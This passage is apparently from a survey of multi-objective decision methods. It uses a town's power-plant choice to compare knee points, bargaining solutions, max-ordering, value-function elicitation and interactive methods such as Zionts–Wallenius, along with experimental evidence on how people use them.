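They all lie on the plane 5y₁ + 5y₂ − y₃ = 4. Minimising the left-hand side favours a higher, and therefore worse, third score. An added option that scores (0.4, 0.4, 1) has a left-hand side of 3 and becomes the knee, although the third extreme dominates it. Searching only among efficient options, as Jia and colleagues do, rules out that option, but a bad third score still counts in an option's favour.

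This happened when Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp (2026), in *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making*, computed knee weights for the three objectives of a heating, ventilation and air-conditioning controller. The weights were −0.0239, 0.9673 and −0.0088, and the point they selected was dominated and lay far outside the plotted part of the frontier. Setting the negative weights to zero would leave only the second objective, so the result would be that objective's extreme rather than a compromise.

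They trace the trouble to the extremes themselves, which often lie where the frontier is almost flat or vertical. Their repair replaces each extreme with the best option on that objective whose trade-offs stay within a preset bound:

1. Minimise each objective alone, and use the results to normalise the scores.
2. For each objective, minimise a weighted sum that gives it a weight of 1 and every other objective a small positive weight. They set this weight by an angle of 3 degrees, which makes it about 0.05 and keeps the trade-offs below 20.
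3. Draw the plane through these new points and compute the knee weights from it.

The new weights for the controller were 0.0306, 0.9527 and 0.0167. All three are positive, so the solution is efficient, and Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp describe it as a balanced trade-off. The repair takes six optimisations instead of three. It also shrinks the region worth searching, since only 186 of the 1,520 frontier points they had computed fell inside the box that the new extremes define.

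The repair doesn't guarantee positive weights. In the example with the plane 5y₁ + 5y₂ − y₃ = 4, an angle of 3 degrees does not move any of the three extremes, so the weight on the third objective stays negative. The angle also depends on a preference, since choosing 3 degrees means deciding that giving up about 19 normalised units of one objective for one unit of another is too much.

### Bargaining solutions

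In 1950 John Nash asked how two people should settle on one of several agreements when each gives them different utilities. If they fail to agree, they get the utilities of a fixed *disagreement point*. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over that point. To apply it to the town, the analyst treats the objectives as the people and the nadir point, (200, 40), as the disagreement point.

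| Plant | Cost saved (million euros) | Emissions saved (kilotonnes) | Product | Normalised product | Smaller share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 8 | **720** | **0.36** | 0.40 |
| C | 70 | 10 | 700 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| D | 55 | 11 | 605 | 0.30 | **0.55** |
| E | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nash's rule picks B by a small margin. On the plot, the product is the area of the rectangle with the plant at its lower left corner and the nadir point at its upper right, so the rule picks the plant that dominates the largest area by itself. Changing the units multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't affect the choice.

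The implied price at each plant is the cost saving divided by the emissions saving, which is 11.25 million euros per kilotonne at B and 7 million at C. Moving from B to C costs 10 million per kilotonne, which lies between the two. The move cuts the cost saving by 22 per cent and raises the emissions saving by 25 per cent. The product of the two savings falls because 0.78 × 1.25 is less than 1.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975, the farthest feasible agreement along the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. It gives each person the same share of the largest gain they could have had. A list of plants may include none on this line, so the analyst maximises the smaller of the two shares. This picks D, which is exactly on the line, with 55 per cent of the largest possible gain on both objectives. With equal weights this is the smallest-gain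 rule of Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl, so it always picks the plant with the smallest Chebyshev distance from the ideal point.

### The axioms that separate them

Both solutions satisfy the same three conditions but differ in the fourth. The agreement is efficient, it gives equal gains when the problem is symmetric, and it stays the same when the zero or unit of one person's utility changes.

- Nash requires *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, as in the axioms for the Euclidean rule, but holds the disagreement point fixed instead of the ideal point.
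- Kalai and Smorodinsky require *monotonicity*. If new agreements appear and the first person's best possible utility stays the same, the second person must not end up worse off. The same holds with the two people exchanged.

Each set of four conditions determines a unique rule if the feasible utilities form a convex, compact set that contains every point between the disagreement point and any feasible point. For Nash's rule, we can shift and rescale each utility so that disagreement is (0, 0) and the agreement with the highest product is (1, 1).

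1. No feasible point has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, moving a small distance from (1, 1) towards it would stay feasible, by convexity, and would raise the product above 1.
2. The feasible set therefore lies inside the triangle u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2 with neither utility negative. The triangle is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry force the choice (1, 1) there.
3. Shrinking the triangle to the actual set keeps (1, 1), so the choice stays the same.

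In the other proof, disagreement is at (0, 0), the ideal point is at (1, 1), and (t, t) is the last feasible point on the line between them. The set of mixtures of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (t, t) is symmetric, so the choice from it is (t, t). Adding the remaining agreements leaves both people's best utilities at 1, so by monotonicity neither can lose. Since (t, t) is efficient, neither can gain without the other losing, so the choice stays at (t, t).

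The town's plants show both conflicts. If E withdraws and the disagreement point stays at (200, 40), Nash's rule still picks B, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule switches from D to B because the largest possible emissions saving falls from 20 to 11 kilotonnes. This switch violates independence. If E stays and B bids late, Nash's rule picks C until B arrives. Adding B doesn't change the largest possible saving on either criterion, but Nash's rule then picks B, which cuts the chosen plant's emissions saving from 10 kilotonnes to 8 and violates monotonicity.

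When the options form a finite list, the maximin rule can also violate monotonicity. Without D it picks C, and adding D lowers the cost saving of its choice from 70 million euros to 55 million. The uniqueness proofs require convexity, which bargaining theory gets by letting people agree to toss a coin between two agreements, but a council is unlikely to choose its power plant by coin toss.

### Objectives are not people

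Symmetry makes sense for two people with equal standing, but there is no general reason to treat cost and emissions as equals. A poor town, for example, may reasonably care more about cost.

The condition on units is even harder to carry over. Utilities of different people have no common unit, so a rule for people should not depend on one. But a council knows what a million euros is worth and may know roughly what a kilotonne is worth. Suppose all the differences in emissions were a thousand times smaller, so that A emitted 20.020 kilotonnes and E 20.000. Every normalised score would stay the same, so Nash's rule would still pick B, which would cost 10 million euros more than A to save 8 tonnes a year. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would still pick D, at a cost of 45 million to save 11 tonnes. The knee rule, which also normalises, would pick B.

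In bargaining, monotonicity protects a person from losing out when their opportunities improve. This reason doesn't apply to a criterion such as emissions, and a council that chooses B over C when B becomes available may just prefer the cheaper plant. Independence carries over more easily, since it would be odd to change plants because one the council hadn't chosen is no longer available.

The disagreement point also causes a practical difficulty. A council that fails to choose does not end up at the nadir point, and one extravagant bid can move that point. If E's price rose to 300 million euros, Nash's rule would pick D, with a product of 1,705 against 1,700 for C. A council with a real fallback can use that as the disagreement point instead. If the town would otherwise buy power at a cost of 230 million euros, with emissions of 36 kilotonnes, A is excluded because its emissions are higher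 than the fallback's. The products are 480 for B, 600 for C and 595 for D, so the rule picks C.

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, argue that any theory of compromise between people requires a comparison of their utilities, and propose one. Each person rates a policy by the fraction of all possible policies that are no better for them, and the compromise is the policy with the highest minimum rating. In their example, the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus choose a number x between 0 and 1. Caesar wants it low and Bibulus high. If the analyst writes their utilities as 1 − x and √x, maximising the smaller utility gives x = 0.38. Their ratings are 1 − x and x under any utility formula that represents the same preferences, so the compromise is always x = 0.5.

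Echenique and Núñez also design a procedure that leads to this outcome without an arbitrator who knows the preferences. Caesar offers a set of policies. Bibulus either picks one from it or replies with a set at least as large, from which Caesar must pick. If Caesar offered only the policies from 0 to 0.4, Bibulus would reply with those from 0.6 to 1, and the best Caesar could pick would be 0.6. Caesar's best opening offer is the set from 0 to 0.5, from which Bibulus picks 0.5.

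The ratings depend on which policies count as possible. Among the town's seven bids, B and C tie, since each is at least as good as four of them on its weaker objective. If the analyst first removes F and G, C wins alone. The theory assumes a continuous range of policies with a fixed way of measuring its size. On a short list, a bidder could change the ratings by submitting extra bids.

### Worst score first

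*Max-ordering* chooses the option whose worst score is best. It suits objectives that share a unit and are equally important, such as ambulance response times in several districts. With the town's raw scores, it would compare only costs, because every cost in millions exceeds every emissions figure in kilotonnes, and A and G would tie. With normalised scores, it chooses D, as the Chebyshev distance does.

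The rule uses only the worst score, so it guarantees only a weakly efficient option. *Lexicographic max-ordering* fixes this by sorting each option's scores from worst to best, comparing the worst scores, then breaking ties by the second worst, and so on. Suppose one ambulance plan has response times of 9, 8 and 4 minutes in three districts and another has 5, 9 and 6. Both have a worst time of 9 minutes, but the second plan wins because its next-worst time is 6 minutes rather than 8.

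The winner is always efficient. If one option dominates another, each of its sorted scores is no higher than the other's score in the same position, and at least one is lower, so it ranks ahead.

The second-worst score is awkward to minimise directly, because which district it belongs to changes with the plan. Ogryczak and Śliwiński avoid this by minimising the worst score, then the sum of the two worst, then the sum of the three worst, holding each earlier result fixed. The sum of the t worst scores is the lowest value, over all numbers r, of

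t·r + max(0, f₁ − r) + … + max(0, fₚ − r).

For times of 5, 9 and 6 and t = 2, choosing r = 6 gives 12 + 3 = 15, which is the sum of the two largest times, 9 + 6. An analyst can write this formula with linear constraints, so a linear problem stays linear.

The rule sets no limit on how much the other scores can worsen to improve the worst one. It ranks response times of 10, 10 and 10 minutes above 11, 1 and 1, although the second option is 9 minutes faster in each of two districts and one minute slower in the third. It also ranks A and E equally on normalised scores, because both sort to (1, 0).

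### The rules side by side

The table compares the main rules on three versions of the town's list: the original bids, the bids after E withdraws, and the bids after E raises its price to 300 million euros. The first six rows use information from the council. The rest use only the bids, except for the reference point, which also needs targets.

| Rule | Original bids | E withdraws | E costs 300 million |
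|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 5 million euros per kilotonne | B | B | B |
| Cheapest plant within 30 kilotonnes | C | C | C |
| Cost first, emissions to break ties | A | A | A |
| Emissions first, cost to break ties | E | D | E |
| Goals of 140 million and 27 kilotonnes, with 10 penalty points per kilotonne | D | D | D |
| Aspiration levels (110, 25), reservation levels (150, 33) | C | C | C |
| Reference point (150, 35), scale from the bids | C | C | B |
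| Knee, equal normalised weights, or lowest total regret | B | B | B and C tie |
| Euclidean distance from the ideal point | C | B | D |
| TOPSIS | B | B | C |
| Nash product | B | B | D |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, Chebyshev distance, or normalised max-ordering | D | B | D |

The number of rules that choose B is little reason to build it, because some of the rules are the same calculation under different names. Among the rules that use the council's own figures and take no scale from the bids, only emissions first changes its choice, and only because its winner has withdrawn. Every rule that takes its scale from the bids changes its choice or produces a tie in at least one column.

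### A knee that costs twice as much

*Multiobjective optimization-based design and dispatch of islanded, hybrid microgrids* shows how much the solutions chosen by these rules can differ on a real problem. The study computes 200 designs for a power system in Timbila, Kenya, with a 16-kilowatt diesel generator. Its objectives include the cost of electricity, emissions and "dumped" energy, the surplus that the system can neither use nor store. The table shows what different rules select.

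| Rule | Cost (dollars per kilowatt-hour) | Emissions (kilograms a year) | Energy dumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 0.186 | 1,375 | 10.1% |
| TOPSIS, cost weighted four times as heavily | 0.195 | 2,236 | 8.4% |
| Nearest to the ideal point | 0.217 | 2,508 | 6.6% |
| TOPSIS, equal weights | 0.223 | 1,675 | 7.3% |
| Knee | 0.401 | 16,602 | 0.0% |

The knee costs more than twice as much as the cheapest design and emits twelve times as much. Its only advantage is that it dumps almost no energy, because it uses half the solar panels and more diesel. According to the study, a designer who does not value dump reduction highly would not choose it. Many designers might not value dump reduction for its own sake, since the cost of electricity already includes the panels that produce the surplus.

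The choice of objectives adds to the problem because emissions and the share of energy from fossil fuel rise and fall together almost perfectly, and one design is best on both. Four objectives vary along the frontier, but it has only three distinct extremes, which don't determine a unique plane in four dimensions. The analyst then needs another convention to choose a plane and find the design farthest below it.

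In 500 simulated years of varying weather and demand, the knee had the highest cost and emissions of the six designs that the study compares in detail. With a 7-kilowatt generator, the rules' results differ less. The knee costs 0.231 dollars, compared with 0.186 for cost-weighted TOPSIS and 0.177 for the design nearest the ideal.

### Natural choice or hidden price

Engineers often present the knee as the obvious choice. *A Theoretical and Algorithmic Characterization of Bulge Knees* (2015) recommends the point of maximum bulge because it has good trade-offs and lies close to the ideal point. In *Data-Driven Surrogate Modeling for Micromixing of Non-Newtonian Fluids*, Sharma and Mahapatra (2026) design tiny channels that mix fluids, and call the knee "the most favorable compromise" between good mixing and low pressure loss. They say that further mixing beyond the knee takes disproportionately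 more pumping power.

Sharma and Mahapatra's rule measures distance from the line between the two ends of the frontier, which also fixes a rate of exchange between mixing and pressure drop. The frontier runs from a mixing index of about 0.21 at a pressure drop of 16 pascals to 0.38 at 817 pascals, so 0.01 of mixing is worth about 47 pascals. That figure depends heavily on a high-pressure design that few people would build. The rule gives one knee among the simulated designs and another on a frontier predicted by a statistical model. The second has 17.9 per cent less pressure drop and 3.2 per cent less mixing than the first. Someone who needs thorough mixing might reject both. Sharma and Mahapatra also report the best design under each of five pressure limits, which lets users decide how much pressure drop to accept.

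The case for the knee is strongest where the frontier has a sharp corner. B is the best plant over a wide range of prices, so the rule's figure of 5 million euros per kilotonne matters little. On a smooth curve, the knee minimises the weighted sum at only one exchange rate. For the disc, that rate is one unit of the first objective for one unit of the second, so a decision-maker with any other rate would prefer a different point.

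## Asking the decision-maker: value functions and interactive methods

The automatic rules give different answers for the town's plants because each one uses a preference that the council never stated. An analyst can instead question the council and fit a formula to its answers. The most general formula of this kind is a *value function* V, which gives each objective vector one number. V(y) is greater than V(y′) exactly when the decision-maker prefers y to y′, and equal to it when the decision-maker is indifferent. A higher V is therefore better, although lower scores on the objectives are better. Economists often say "utility function", but Miettinen reserves that term for problems with uncertain outcomes.

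### When a value function exists

For a finite list of plants, a value function exists if the council's preferences meet two conditions. They must be *complete*, meaning that for any two plants the council either prefers one or is indifferent. They must also be *transitive*, meaning that if the council likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, then it likes C at least as much as A. The analyst can then value each plant by counting the plants the council likes no better, including the plant itself. If the council ranks the plants C, B, D, A, E, F, G from best to worst, their values are 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

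Completeness is often the harder condition to meet. A council may be unable to choose between C and E both before and after C's price drops by a million euros. It is then not indifferent between them, and no value function can represent its preferences.

When scores can vary continuously, the two conditions do not guarantee that a value function exists. Suppose the council always puts cost first and uses emissions only to break ties, and that every cost from 100 to 200 million euros and every emissions level from 20 to 40 kilotonnes is possible. At each cost, a value function would have to give a plant with 20 kilotonnes a higher value than one with 40, and some fraction lies between those two values. Cheaper plants all have higher values than more expensive ones, so the ranges for different costs never overlap, and each cost needs a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between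 100 and 200 than there are fractions, so no value function can represent these priorities.

The economist Gérard Debreu (1954), in *Representation of a Preference Ordering by a Numerical Function*, showed that a third condition, continuity, removes the problem. Continuity means that if the decision-maker strictly prefers one vector to another, small enough changes to either do not reverse the preference. Strict priorities violate continuity. At equal cost the council prefers 20 kilotonnes to 40, but it would choose the dirtier plant if that plant were one cent cheaper. If preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and the possible vectors form a connected region, a continuous value function exists.

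A value function is not unique, because squaring positive values, or applying any other increasing function to them, leaves the ranking unchanged. It is therefore meaningless to say that one plant has twice the value of another.

### Why the best option is efficient

A value function is *strictly monotone* if lowering some score without raising any other always raises V.

**Theorem.** If a feasible option x* maximises a strictly monotone value function, x* is efficient.

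A feasible option that dominated x* would score lower on at least one objective and higher on none, so its value would be higher than that of x*, which is impossible. Lampariello and colleagues also prove a weaker result, that the best option is weakly efficient if V is certain to rise only when every score improves.

Conversely, every efficient option is the best one for some strictly monotone value function. Let y* be a nondominated point and g a strictly monotone function with values between 0 and 1. Let h equal g + 1 for every vector at least as good as y* on all objectives, and g for all other vectors. Then h is also strictly monotone, because a vector that gets the extra 1 still gets it after any improvement. Among the feasible vectors, only y* gets the extra 1, since any other that did would dominate y*, so h is highest at y*. Monotonicity alone therefore cannot narrow the choice among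 plants A to E.

### The additive form

To choose among the five plants, the analyst needs a more specific formula. The usual one is the *additive* value function,

V(y) = w₁v₁(y₁) + w₂v₂(y₂) + … + wₚvₚ(yₚ).

Each vᵢ depends on one objective and runs from 0 at the worst level considered to 1 at the best. The weights wᵢ are positive and sum to 1. A weighted sum of the scores is the special case in which every vᵢ is a straight line.

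The additive form assumes that the value of improving one objective doesn't depend on the levels of the others. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa describe how to test this. Two objectives are *preferentially independent* of the rest if the decision-maker's choices between options that differ only on those two don't depend on the levels the options share on the others. If there are at least three objectives, preferences are continuous and every objective matters, an additive value function exists exactly when every pair of objectives is preferentially independent of the rest.

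Suppose the town adds distance from the nearest school as a third objective. The council might pay 5 million euros to remove a kilotonne of emissions from a plant on the edge of town and 15 million to remove one from a plant beside the school. Cost and emissions are then not preferentially independent of distance, so no additive value function fits the council's preferences. The analyst may be able to restore independence by replacing emissions and distance with one objective, the pollution that reaches the children.

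With only two objectives, additivity needs a different test because there are no other objectives for the pair to be independent of. Suppose that, starting from a cost of 100 million euros, the council would pay at most 10 million to cut emissions from 40 to 36 kilotonnes, and the same to cut them from 32 to 26. If its value function is additive, the two cuts have equal value, so the most it would pay for each must also be equal when it starts from 150 million. If it would then pay at most 8 million for one and 5 million for the other, its preferences are not additive.

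### Questions that determine the function

The analyst can find the shape of each vᵢ by *midvalue splitting*. For emissions, the analyst first asks for the level m at which a cut from 40 kilotonnes to m is as valuable as a further cut from m to 20. Suppose the council answers 32. The analyst then splits the range from 32 to 20 in the same way, and the council answers 30, perhaps because the region publishes a list of towns that emit more than 30. The values are therefore 0 at 40 kilotonnes, 0.5 at 32, 0.75 at 30 and 1 at 20, with straight lines in between. For cost, suppose the council says that each million euros matters equally between 100 and 200 million, which gives one straight line.

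A *trade-off question* then determines the weights. One hypothetical plant costs 110 million euros and emits 40 kilotonnes, and another emits 32 kilotonnes. The council must say what cost would make the second exactly as good as the first. If it answers 160 million, it would pay an extra 50 million, half of the cost range, for an emissions cut worth half as much as the full emissions range. Half of w₁ then equals half of w₂, so the weights are equal.

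*Swing questions* are easier to answer. The council imagines a plant with the worst cost, 200 million euros, and the worst emissions, 40 kilotonnes, and says which of the two it would improve to its best level first. Suppose it chooses cost and gives that swing 100 points, and gives the emissions swing 70. The weights are then 100/170, or about 0.59, for cost and 70/170, or about 0.41, for emissions.

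| Plant | Cost value | Emissions value | V with trade-off weights | V with swing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.588 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.700 | **0.735** |
| C | 0.70 | 0.75 | **0.725** | 0.721 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.663 | 0.643 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.412 |

The two sets of answers lead to different plants. The full emissions swing is worth 100 million euros according to the trade-off answer, but only 70 million according to the swing answer. An analyst has to ask both kinds of question to notice the conflict, and can then point it out and let the council reconsider.

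The wording of the questions can also influence the answers. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first number mentioned. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025) tested it on midvalue splitting with 320 people and found that the starting point the analyst suggests can change the result. For example, an analyst who opens with "Would 30 be the halfway level?" may get a lower answer than one who opens with 36. Rezaei (2020), in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, found the same bias both in university students who answered swing questions and in those who used SMART, which rates the importance of each objective directly.

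Kaliszewski and Zionts (2004), in *A generalization of the Zionts-Wallenius multiple criteria decision making algorithm*, describe eliciting a complete value function before the search as formally elegant but impractical. Even a decision-maker who can state one has no further role while a "black-box procedure" picks the solution.

### Answers that no set of weights can explain

Analysts often save effort by assuming that the value function is linear, so that one price per kilotonne describes it. A few answers from the decision-maker can disprove this assumption. Under a linear function, as with weighted sums, C beats B only at a price above 10 million euros per kilotonne and beats E only at a price below 7 million, so no single price fits a council that prefers C to both. Preferring both A and E to B also rules out a linear function, because A beats B only at a price below 1.25 million and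 E beats B only at a price above 7.5 million.

Neither council has made a mistake. The additive function with equal weights ranks C above both B and E. This function implies that the council would pay up to 12.5 million euros per kilotonne between 32 and 30 kilotonnes, where the town gets off the region's list, and 2.5 million per kilotonne below 30. The answers therefore refute the assumption of a constant price per kilotonne, which the analyst should drop rather than ask the council to be more consistent.

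### Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg: local exchange rates

Interactive methods don't require the whole function. In *An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization* (1972), Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg assume that the decision-maker has a value function but cannot write it down. They ask only about its slope at one point at a time, and illustrate the method with the running of an academic department.

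The main question concerns the *marginal rate of substitution*, which is the amount of one objective that the decision-maker would give up for one unit of another, starting from the current scores. The steps are:

1. Choose a feasible starting option and one objective to serve as the unit of comparison.
2. Ask for the marginal rate of substitution between that objective and each of the others at the current option.
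3. Replace each objective by its straight-line approximation at the current option. Use the rates as weights, and find the feasible option with the lowest weighted sum. This is the target.
4. Show the decision-maker several options on the straight line between the current option and the target, and let them pick the best.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the chosen option. Stop when the target is the current option itself, or when the decision-maker is content.

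The method needs options that vary continuously, so it cannot run on a list of seven plants, but it can run on the disc of radius 1 centred at (1, 1). Suppose the decision-maker answers as if V were −(y₁² + 4y₂²), without knowing this formula. The rate at any point is then 4y₂/y₁. V is highest on the disc near (0.45, 0.17), and the last column shows how far V is below that maximum.

| Round | Current point | Units of the first objective given up per unit of the second | Target | Part of the way chosen | Shortfall in V at the current point |
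|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 4 | (0.76, 0.03) | all | 4.69 |
| 2 | (0.76, 0.03) | 0.16 | (0.01, 0.84) | 15% | 0.27 |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.15) | 0.92 | (0.26, 0.32) | 53% | 0.20 |
| 4 | (0.44, 0.24) | 2.19 | (0.58, 0.09) | 75% | 0.12 |
| 5 | (0.55, 0.13) | – | – | – | 0.06 |

The first round removes 94 per cent of the shortfall. The path then zigzags, because each target lies on the far side of the best point. Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg chose this search technique, published by Frank and Wolfe in 1956, because it makes rapid progress in the early rounds and a busy decision-maker will not answer fifty rounds of questions. If the value function is linear, one round is enough.

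The points in rounds 3 to 5 all lie inside the disc, so other points dominate them. This happens because a straight line between two points on a curved frontier passes through the interior. Miettinen therefore warns that the final answer may not be efficient. The analyst can fix this by moving each option onto the frontier before showing it, which takes more computation.

The convergence proof assumes that the feasible set is convex and compact, that the objectives are differentiable, and that the value function is differentiable and concave as a function of the options. It also assumes that the decision-maker's answers become more and more exact, which is implausible. To measure a slope accurately, the analyst must ask about tiny changes, but nobody can tell the difference between 32 and 32.001 kilotonnes. Miettinen cites an example by Nakayama in which the method stops at the wrong solution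 because the decision-maker can't notice such small changes. She also cites a 1974 analysis in which Dyer found that, under certain assumptions, imprecise answers only slow the method down.

The questions themselves are also hard to answer. Miettinen quotes an example from Hemming, who imagined asking a politician how much extra unemployment would exactly offset a one per cent fall in the inflation rate.

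### Zionts and Wallenius: comparisons that narrow the weights

It is much easier to say which of two options is better. In *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem* (1976), Zionts and Wallenius use yes-or-no answers of this kind to narrow down the weights of a linear value function:

1. Pick any positive weights and find the option with the lowest weighted sum. It is a corner of the convex hull of the feasible scores.
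2. Find the neighbouring efficient corners, and ask the decision-maker to compare each one with the current option.
3. Turn each answer into an inequality that the weights must satisfy.
4. Pick new weights that satisfy all the inequalities, and repeat.
5. Stop when the decision-maker prefers none of the neighbours.

If two corners are too close to compare, the analyst asks about the exchange rate between them. For instance, if one costs 0.1 million euros more and emits 0.05 kilotonnes less, the analyst asks whether the council would be willing to pay 2 million euros per kilotonne avoided. Kaliszewski and Zionts point out that a yes or no gives the same inequality as a direct comparison.

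For the town, the corners are A, B and E, and one price does the work of the weights.

| Round | Price tried (million euros per kilotonne) | Plant | Question | Answer | Prices left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | A or B? | B | above 1.25 |
| 2 | 10 | E | E or B? | B | 1.25 to 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | B | none left | – | 1.25 to 7.5 |

The method stops at B after two answers, since every remaining price selects B. The council never has to name a price.

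The result is right if the council's preferences are linear. But a council with the additive function and equal weights gives the same two answers, because it values B at 0.700 and both A and E at 0.500. It also gets B, even though it prefers C and answered every question truthfully, because the procedure never shows it C.

If the analyst also asks "B or C?", the council answers C, which implies a price above 10 million, and no price fits all its answers. In such cases, Zionts and Wallenius delete the oldest answers until some weights fit the rest. Deleting "B over A" still leaves no price that fits. Deleting "B over E" as well leaves only prices above 10 million, so the method proposes E, which the council likes less than B or C.

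Zionts and Wallenius extended the method beyond linear preferences, to concave value functions in 1976 and to *pseudoconcave* ones in *An Interactive Multiple Objective Linear Programming Method* (1983). With a pseudoconcave function, if a small step in some direction brings no first-order gain, a longer step in that direction brings no gain either. For problems with linear objectives and constraints, they proved that an option is the best if the decision-maker rejects the exchange rate along every efficient edge leading away from it. Rejecting only the neighbouring corners is not enough, because there may be a better option between corners, which another algorithm would have to find.

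According to Kaliszewski and Zionts, the exchange-rate questions mattered little in later applications because the method proposes only corners of the frontier. Their version handles convex problems whose frontiers have no corners. It also lets the decision-maker set the largest trade-off that an acceptable option may leave unused, which limits the ratios between the weights.

According to Miettinen, the decision-maker answers fewer but harder questions in Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg's procedure, while Zionts and Wallenius's may involve a great many easy ones when the problem has many corners.

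### What happened when people used them

The first experiments gave conflicting results. In 1973 Dyer had nine students choose an engine for a car, using the Geoffrion–Dyer–Feinberg method and a trial-and-error procedure in which they typed in the scores they wanted and the computer reported whether any engine could achieve them. His results favoured the Geoffrion–Dyer–Feinberg method, and he concluded that untrained people could use it.

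Two years later, in *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization*, Wallenius repeated the comparison with 36 business students and managers, who planned production, inventory and labour for a fictitious company with three objectives. He added STEM, a method in which users see a compromise and say which objectives they would relax. The participants judged their confidence in the answer, how easy each method was to use and understand, and how useful its information was. Wallenius also compared how quickly the methods converged. Trial and error competed surprisingly well with both formal methods. The Geoffrion–Dyer–Feinberg method did less well because people found the marginal rates hard to estimate. Wallenius noted that trial and error might do worse on more complex problems.

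Buchanan and Daellenbach (1987), in *A comparative evaluation of interactive solution methods for multiple objective decision models*, had 24 students and academic staff plan the production of electrical components for lamps, again with three objectives. They compared four methods. The first was Zionts and Wallenius's method. The second asks the user to rate proposed exchange rates on a scale. The third, by Steuer and Choo, shows a spread of efficient options, lets the user pick a favourite, and then shows a tighter spread around it. The fourth, a "naive" method, takes a point the user suggests and returns a nearby option on the frontier, much like a reference point method.

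The participants clearly preferred Steuer and Choo's method, and the naive method again did surprisingly well. The Zionts–Wallenius method came last on relative preference, confidence in the answer, ease of use and ease of understanding. Miettinen reports that the participants did not find it difficult, but felt powerless because it chose every question and they could not steer it.

More recent work also finds that control matters to users. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) compared searches led by the designer, searches led by an optimisation program, and searches in which the two worked together through written conversation. Designers felt significantly less in control when the program led. Their sense of control did not differ significantly between leading alone and sharing the work.

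*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) studied a method in which the user sets a soft and a hard bound for each objective, much like aspiration and reservation levels. By the second round of feedback, its users reached good trade-offs more effectively than users of the alternatives, which included ranking all the options. They also rated the method as more complex, and the paper suggests that setting exact numbers on sliders may take more mental effort than ranking options or picking one of two. Users were more confident in their decisions, mainly because of an added sensitivity analysis.

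These experiments don't settle which method is best. Miettinen cites a 1992 review by Olson, which concluded that the tests differed too much in their settings and participants to answer that question. Nearly all the early tests used linear problems, and the reports seldom described the screens people used, although a bad display can make a good method fail. Many of the participants were students with nothing at stake. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) lists one study in which 200 students compared sites for storing nuclear waste and another in which 146 students and university staff compared coffee shops. The results also rest mostly on what users liked, which may not be what helped them choose well. For example, a user can feel confident in a dominated option if nobody shows them the one that dominates it.

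### Replacing people with a formula

Some researchers avoid this last problem by simulating a user with a known value function, so that they can measure how good the final answer is. In 1988 Mote, Olson and Venkataramanan compared six methods this way on a problem from the natural gas business, and none was clearly best.

*ParetoChat*, a 2026 interface in which a language model turns ordinary requests into settings for an optimiser, was tested in a similar way. A second language model played the decision-maker. It had a hidden value function, read the user guide for each method, and asked for new solutions until it was satisfied. On problems of packing items and covering tasks, ParetoChat examined fewer solutions than a reference point method and NIMBUS, a method that asks users to sort the objectives into those that should improve, stay the same or get worse. The quality of its answers was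 less consistent, though extra rounds improved them. In a trial on past data from a food delivery company, the interface sometimes misread requests, so the paper recommends letting users see and correct the settings.

A simulated user can test whether a method finds the best option for fixed preferences, but not how a person reacts to fatigue or a confusing question. Shin and Ravindran tried to account for some of these reactions in 1992 by multiplying the simulated answers by random numbers. However, people's biases, unlike random errors, can all push answers in the same direction.

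Buchanan and Corner (1997), in *The effects of anchoring in interactive MCDM solution methods*, tested for one such bias by examining whether the starting point affected where participants finished. Participants faced a continuous problem with three objectives and used either a free search, in which they decided where to look next, or the Zionts–Wallenius method. With a fixed value function and accurate answers, the starting point should make no difference. For the town, starting from A and starting from E both lead to B. But a council that has just seen A will think of B as 10 million euros more expensive, while one that has just seen E will think of B as a saving of 90 million. If that changes the council's answers, the two sessions may end at different plants.

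### Are preferences found or made?

Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg, and Zionts and Wallenius, all assume that the value function exists before the session starts, so that the questions reveal it and wrong answers are measurement errors. This assumption gives their convergence proofs meaning, because a method can converge on the best option only if one already exists. It also gives the analyst a reason to ask the same thing in two ways. If trade-off questions lead to C and swing questions to B, at least one answer must be wrong, and further questions may show which.

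Others think that people form many of their preferences while they are deciding. Wierzbicki expects the user's preferences to change during the process, and argues that a program should follow simple instructions, such as targets, rather than build a model of the user's utility. Buchanan (1994) had 24 management students use three methods on two quite different problems. He took the related view that an interactive method should give people both a solution and a chance to learn about their own preferences.

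Anchoring is evidence for this second view, at least for unfamiliar choices. If a suggested number can move someone's midvalue, they probably had no precise midvalue before the question. But people may also have a true preference and report it badly, and the anchoring experiments do not separate these explanations. A preference is also not arbitrary just because it was formed late. Few councillors arrive with a price per kilotonne in mind, but many would reject a plant that costs 100 million euros more to save 8 tonnes a year, however the analyst phrased the question.

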